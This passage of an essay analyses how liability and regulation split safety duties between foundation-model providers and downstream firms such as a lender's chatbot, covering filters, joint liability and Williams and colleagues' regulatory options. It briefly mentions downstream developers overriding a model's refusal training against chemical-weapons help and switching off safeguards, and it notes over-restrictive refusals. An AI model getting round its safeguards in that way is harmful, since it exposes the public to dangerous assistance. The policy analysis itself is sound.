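A filter cannot always replace safety training unit for unit, although the game treats a unit of safety from the lender as equal to one from the provider. Suppose the model drafts 100 harmful answers and the lender's filter stops 69 of them, the rate Meta reports for Llama Guard 4. If the provider cuts back on safety and the model drafts 200 harmful answers, the lender needs a filter that stops 169 of them, or 84.5%, to keep the number that reach customers at 31. Such a filter would probably block many more harmless answers, and the lender might have to give up the chatbot. The provider would then lose the lender's business, so it has less to gain from cutting back than it does in the game.

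#### The provider's own legal duties

The backfiring result depends on a rule that falls mainly on the downstream company. EU law does not work that way for psychological injuries, because a customer can claim directly from the provider of a defective model. The AI Act also imposes duties on providers, although a duty to document a model does not require the model to be safe. The law is much closer to such a rule for lost savings, which customers can usually recover only from the lender. If providers do cut back on safety because downstream companies carry the duties, financial advice is a likely place for it.

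#### Downstream firms that cannot pay

Companies in the game either meet the standard or leave the market, but real companies can also ignore a risk because they could never pay for the harm. In the example with the two precautions, suppose the lender alone is liable but has only 200. It can't lose more than that, so the filter, which costs 15, reduces its expected payment only from 20 to 10, and the lender doesn't buy it. The provider isn't liable, so it has no reason to act either, and the total expected cost rises to 100, the worst result in the table.

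Joint and several liability helps because the provider has to pay whatever the lender cannot. If an injury would cost the lender its 200 and the provider the other 800, the provider does the safety training, and the total falls to 65. The provider also gains a reason to make sure the lender is careful. Because a filter would reduce the provider's expected payment by 32, the provider would benefit from giving the lender a discount of 15 to install one, which would bring the total down to 40. An indemnity from the lender would change little, since the lender would have no money left to pay it.

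The main economic reason not to rely on the downstream company alone is that many firms that build on foundation models are small, and one large damages award could exceed everything they own. Compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose as holding the provider liable too, but insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary policies.

### Whether to regulate downstream firms directly

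If the provider bore every duty, the lender would have no financial reason to install a filter, and it might already fear that installing one would create a new duty to customers. Yet the lender is the only company that can see how its customers use the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues start with the danger that a downstream firm makes the model less safe, a possibility the game rules out. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model by fine-tuning, scaffolding (software built around the model) or other means. A firm that uses the model unchanged falls outside their discussion. The lender's system prompt and filter may count as scaffolding, but they are mainly concerned with changes that add dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards.

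One argument for regulating downstream developers directly is that rules for model providers can otherwise fail. A provider might train its model to refuse to help anyone obtain chemical weapons, and a downstream developer might then override that training. If the law binds only the provider, the regulator may have no way to act against the developer who caused the danger.

The case against regulating these firms directly is that they are numerous and varied. They range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and grow in number every year. One set of rules would not suit all of them, and compliance costs weigh most on small firms, so regulation could discourage useful products. Many also know too little about the underlying model to comply.

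Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, written mainly with the EU and the UK in mind.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Require some of them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents | The regulator has to find the few developers who matter without burdening the rest |
| Require providers to reduce downstream risks | Make providers install safeguards and limit what customers can change | It won't stop every risk, and providers may become too restrictive |
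| Rely on guidance and existing liability law | Clarify how negligence and similar rules apply to downstream developers | It may not be enough to control the risks |

They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups now, and rules on downstream risks whenever governments regulate providers. Governments should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those that can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. For the lender, this would probably mean guidance and ordinary liability, with direct duties only if it began to fine-tune a highly capable model.

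This recommendation fits the results of the game fairly well, since a requirement for the provider alone raises safety there without backfiring. But the two works address different kinds of harm. Williams and colleagues begin with weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, where a provider can often recognise a dangerous request whoever sends it. The lender's customers are more likely to be harmed by advice that would suit somebody else. A provider can train its model to handle distress well, but it cannot set a useful minimum standard for advice about the lender's own loans.

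An upstream rule could also hurt the lender if the provider responded by removing useful settings. A ban on switching off safeguards would prevent Failure D, but it would also prevent a clinic from getting the frank answers about overdoses that it needs.

### Evidence from real companies

In this research, the argument that providers invest less when their customers add controls is still theoretical. Laufer and colleagues present no data on real companies and describe testing each regulatory approach empirically as "prohibitive". Their simulations of more than 100,000 combinations of minimum standards show only how the formulas behave.

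The behaviour of individual companies is poor evidence of whether downstream controls weaken a provider's incentive to make its models safe. OpenAI's position is that toymakers must keep children safe, but a provider would probably take that position whether it relied on its customers for safety or invested heavily in its own safeguards and wanted customers to do their part. The sale of separate filters is also inconclusive, because a company like Meta, which supplies both a model and a filter, could be using the filter in place of safety training or in addition to it.

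A researcher could test whether downstream controls weaken providers' incentive to make models safe by running the same harmful requests through successive versions of a model, with all customer filters removed. If built-in safeguards weakened after a law placed duties on downstream firms, but not in similar models whose customers faced no new duties, that would be evidence that the law had backfired. The comparison could use December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start. But providers sell the same models in many countries, so it would be hard to find models that the law did not affect.

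The researcher would also have to count the harmless requests that the model refuses. Customers complain about these refusals, and a provider that reduces them may let through a few more harmful answers even while spending more on safety. So a lower refusal rate by itself would be weak evidence that the provider had cut its safety effort. The best evidence would be what providers spend on safety training and which tests they skip, but they have little reason to publish either.
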